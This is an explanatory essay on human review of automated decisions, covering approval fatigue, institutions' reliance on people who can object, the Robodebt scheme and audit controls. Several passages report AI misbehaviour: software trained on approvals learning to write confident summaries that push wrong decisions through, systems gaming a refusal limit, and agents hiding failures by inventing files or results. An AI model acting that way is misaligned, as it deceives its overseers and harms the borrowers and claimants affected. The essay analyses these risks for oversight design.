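Human review can raise an alarm even if officers usually fail to see the harm, recognise it or refuse the loan, because they review so many cases. If 5,000 harmful loans come up for review and officers refuse only 1 per cent of them, that makes 50 refusals, enough for a curious manager to investigate. But only a few managers can pass the warning on, and reviewing more files won't help if those managers are unwilling to listen.

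### When approvals become training data

Human review can make matters worse if the software learns from what reviewers accept. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and can present them to an officer in two ways. The figures in the table are invented.

| What the officer sees | Wrong recommendations approved | Right recommendations approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
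| The full file, including doubts | 50 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 905 |
| A short, confident summary | 90 of 100 | 882 of 900 | 972 |

Software trained to win approval would learn to write the summary, and 40 more wrong decisions would get through. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that this loop can arise without anyone intending it. The developer uses approval as a proxy for a carefully checked decision, and tired reviewers approve things they haven't checked. As evidence, Mitchell and her colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted AI models that agreed with them more. They describe the full loop as a possibility and do not document a system in which it has happened.

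Software can also learn the wrong thing from refusals. If officers block every loan with repayments above 40 per cent of the borrower's income, the software may start offering loans at 39 per cent. The limit may be useful, but the software still selects the most profitable late payers below it.

Kennedy and colleagues worry that people who check recommendation systems' training data can introduce small errors of their own. These errors may combine into a larger failure that is very hard to trace.

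### AI agents and tired reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues write mainly about AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. A lender's agent might collect an applicant's bank statements, email his employer, compare the statements with the employer's reply and draft a refusal, asking an officer for permission along the way. If the agent asked 15 times per application and the officer handled 40 applications in an eight-hour day, she would have 48 seconds for each request.

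They argue that people doing this work lose the skills it requires because they no longer practise them. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an "irony of automation". A new officer may never learn to assess a difficult application herself.

In studies, users of AI agents report "approval fatigue", in which they stop checking closely what they approve. Experienced programmers overseeing coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes the tests. Other research links long-term use of automated systems to weaker skills and less critical thinking, and early evidence suggests reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model's help. Some agents have concealed failures by inventing files or results, which a hurried reviewer may not notice.

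Much of this evidence concerns programming or writing, and some of it is people's own accounts of their work. It supports the claim about fatigue better than the claim that reviewers permanently lose their judgement. None of the studies described here followed officials who decide on benefits or loans.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three replies, one of which is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They respond that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while the user of an agent has to authorise actions in the middle of a plan that she must keep in mind. This is a real difference, but it doesn't rule out that some people could learn to review actions this way.

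Mitchell and colleagues agree that reviewers need better explanations and records, but these won't solve the problem alone. A tired officer may not read them, and no screen design can give her rest. They recommend that organisations have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, rotate their duties, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from granting it. Developers could group related actions so that she reviews one complete piece of work instead of 15 fragments. They could also check whether an agent's style becomes more confident as its reviewer tires. Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

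The last reply is that reviewers will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on human approval cannot produce it if the approvals come from worn-out reviewers. A developer could train on other measures of success, but somebody would still have to choose them.

### Institutions that need people who can object

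Human involvement may also protect people even if no reviewer spots a bad objective. An institution that needs people to carry out its decisions has to keep enough of them willing to do so.

*Keep humans in the loop*, an essay by Mckernon and Shovelain for the research group Convergence Analysis, applies this idea to coordination failures, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but all end up worse off. For example, countries may keep cutting taxes to attract each other's businesses until none can raise the revenue it wants. Mckernon and Shovelain suggest that such failures would be more severe if people with some empathy filled fewer roles. Workers object to instructions that would hurt someone, managers respond to the objections, and customers and voters can withdraw their support.

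Mckernon and Shovelain picture a system as a network and think some roles in it matter more than others. They would sooner automate a job at the network's edge, such as that of a person entering data alone, than the job of someone who is the only link between two groups. In a benefits agency, the official at the counter may be the only link between claimants and managers. If the agency automates her job, they would want claimants to have another way to reach a person. A commenter on the essay suggests asking which tasks to automate, rather than which roles. Software could add up a claimant's money, for instance, while the official kept her discretion to disregard money collected for a funeral.

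The essay presents all this as a hypothesis and illustrates it, but does not test it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human work. A government needs taxpayers, officials to apply its laws and soldiers to follow its orders, and any of them might refuse.

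Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI took over most of this work, governments and companies would have less reason to look after people. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and so have less need to listen to them. AI systems might also pursue any harmful outcomes that markets or governments already reward, and do it more effectively than people. Companies that grew rich this way could use their money to influence the law, making the trend harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose all ability to influence their future, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

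On this argument, it matters a great deal whether an official must sign each refusal before it goes out. If so, the agency cannot run without officials, and they have some power over it even if they rarely catch errors. If software decides alone and officials only hear appeals, the agency can keep refusing claims while the officials protest.

The mechanism is more convincing than the forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The example of oil states supports only part of the argument, because those states still depend on human officials and police.

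### Officials who go along, and competitors who don't pay

People in these roles often fail to object. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people have committed murder and genocide for an ideology while every institution depended on human workers. They answer that such regimes eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. The collapse may take many years, and an official who only wants to keep her job may never object.

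Discretion can also do harm, because officials who are free to resist bad instructions also have some freedom to resist good ones. An official allowed to disregard a rule to help one claimant could also disregard it to help her own cousin, or apply it more strictly to people she dislikes.

Human review also costs money. If an officer's reading adds €12 to the cost of each application, a lender with 100,000 applications a year pays €1.2 million that a competitor without officers can spend on lower interest rates. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they can no longer compete. This is a problem for Mckernon and Shovelain, who hope people will restrain this kind of race, because the race leads companies to remove those people. A law requiring human review at every lender in a country would remove the disadvantage there, though not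 against lenders abroad. A public agency has no such competitor, but a government looking for savings can put it under similar pressure.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare debts is a good test of both sides, because many people who worked on it objected. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the scheme, which began in 2015, averaged a person's annual income from tax records over the 26 fortnights of the year. If the average was higher than the income she had reported for a fortnight, she had to either show that she had not under-reported her income or repay part of her benefit.

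Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and honestly reported no income for the other half. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year, so the scheme would count A$6,500 as undeclared income from her time on benefits.

Anyone who compared such a notice with the recipient's payslips could see the mistake. A summary of the Royal Commission's findings, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, reports that a 2014 analysis, done before the scheme began, showed that just over 95 per cent of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated manually. That year, lawyers at the department in charge of welfare policy advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law.

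Staff saw the problem too. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who raised concerns about a lack of testing in 2014, and other staff who felt silenced and left. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worried that the process could not find the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. According to the official summary, she told her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016, then her directors, and in January 2017 wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. In anonymous submissions reported by Johnson (2023), other frontline staff said that they and their bosses had known the debts were illegal. These accounts became public only in 2023 and are hard to check, but they fit the documents.

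The objections did not change the scheme. Officials had removed explicit mention of averaging from the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015. When the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017, a senior official misled him, and he found that the scheme was lawful. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that this official and one other had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and that four other people referred to it had not.

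Review on request similarly failed to change the system's objective. On 8 March 2017, an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging incomes was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal, but kept averaging other people's incomes.

The scheme's history also makes it hard to blame automation alone. From July 2016, the scheme sent notices through an online system. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts under this system or notifying people of them. But staff had already been averaging incomes on a much larger scale in a manual programme that began a year earlier. In 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, added a manual step before any debt was calculated by averaging, and the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards.

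Before 2015, officers acted as a restraint on averaging. They used it fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and with other information suggesting that the result was reliable. The department removed that restraint by changing its instructions to officers, which it could do with or without software.

Averaging continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it broke the law. The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). By then, the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

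Robodebt therefore supports Mckernon and Shovelain on one point, since an agency without frontline staff would have had no one like Colleen Taylor to warn it. The agency still continued the scheme for more than three years after her first warnings. Staff recognised the harm and said so, but their superiors wanted the savings. Lawyers and judges outside the department finally stopped the scheme.

### Controls over the whole system

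Robodebt might never have begun if somebody independent had seen the 95 per cent figure in 2014 and had the power to act on it. An independent outcome measure provides that kind of figure. It requires someone who does not run the system to check regularly for results its objective leaves out. At a benefits agency, that person could recalculate a random sample of debts from payslips. At the lender, they could find out how many borrowers miss their rent to keep up with repayments.

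The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The government agreed to consider setting up such a body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. An auditor still depends on the agency for information, as the Ombudsman discovered. The Royal Commission therefore also wanted departments to have a legal duty to help with his investigations.

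Measurements achieve little unless someone can halt the system. Setting the conditions for a halt in advance helps. For example, all new notices could stop if an audit finds that more than 5 per cent of debts are wrong. Otherwise, managers can delay a halt by disputing each bad result. The person with the power to halt the system should not also be responsible for the savings. The department that ran Robodebt was so focused on savings and numbers that stopping was never an option.

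A periodic review allows individual refusals to influence whether the objective is kept. On a fixed date, the people who set the objective must examine the audits, overrides and successful appeals and decide whether to keep it. The Royal Commission recommended ways to bring important tribunal rulings and frontline feedback to senior officials, and both would have been useful in 2017. But people who chose an objective tend to defend it, so the review should include people who did not choose it, such as the welfare groups that the Royal Commission wanted agencies to consult about changes to the benefits system.

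Limits on automatic retraining keep a system from drifting between these reviews. Before the lender replaces its model, it could run the old and new versions on the same applications and have someone examine each one that would get a different result. It could also reject any version that raised a group's refusal rate by more than two percentage points. It should apply that limit to the total change since the last full review, because a refusal rate that rose two points a month could rise 24 points in a year without breaking a monthly limit. Mitchell and colleagues would add that developers should train on approvals only if they also check how carefully people gave them. These checks slow a system's response to real changes, such as a new kind of fraud, so the lender might need an emergency procedure.

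### Lending to people the model would refuse

To learn what would have happened to the people it refused, the lender needs to make random exceptions to its model, like the loans to randomly chosen seasonal workers, because none of these controls provides that information.

Suppose the model predicts that 30 per cent of a group of applicants would default, above the lender's 10 per cent cut-off. The lender picks 200 of them at random and approves their loans. If 24 default, the estimated rate is 12 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/200), or about 4.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7.5 and 16.5 per cent. If the model were right, about 60 people would have defaulted, and a result as low as 24 would be almost impossible by chance.

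The lender now knows that its model is badly wrong about these applicants, but it does not know whether to lend to them, because its cut-off of 10 per cent lies within the margin of error. It would need about 4,000 such loans to narrow the margin to one percentage point. It could instead use the 200 results to improve the model, which might then distinguish safer applicants in the group from riskier ones.

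The lender earns €400 on each repaid loan and loses €3,600 on each default, so it earns €70,400 from the 176 people who repay and loses €86,400 on the other 24. The test therefore costs it €16,000. If the model had been right, the test would have cost €160,000, and the lender has to decide whether to run it before knowing which loss to expect. The lender must also choose the 200 applicants at random, because if officers picked those who looked most reliable, a low default rate might only show that the officers were good at picking.

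The ethical objection is that 24 people end up with debts they cannot repay, after the lender approved their loans against its own model's recommendation. They asked for the loans but probably did not know they were part of an experiment. The lender could tell applicants about the test, make the loans smaller and limit what it recovers from anyone who defaults. But if borrowers knew about that limit beforehand, some might stop paying, which would make the estimate too high.

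Following the model and refusing all 200 would also have harmed people, since on these figures 176 of them would have repaid their loans. The lender would then have kept refusing people like them. For small loans, a limited test with these protections seems justified.

Ignoring automated warnings to test their accuracy would not be justified where a mistake could cost a life. A child-welfare agency could not ignore 200 serious reports of abuse to find out how many children came to harm. It could instead investigate 200 randomly chosen reports that its software had rated low-risk. That would show how often the software misses a child in danger, though most of the 200 families would probably not deserve to be investigated.
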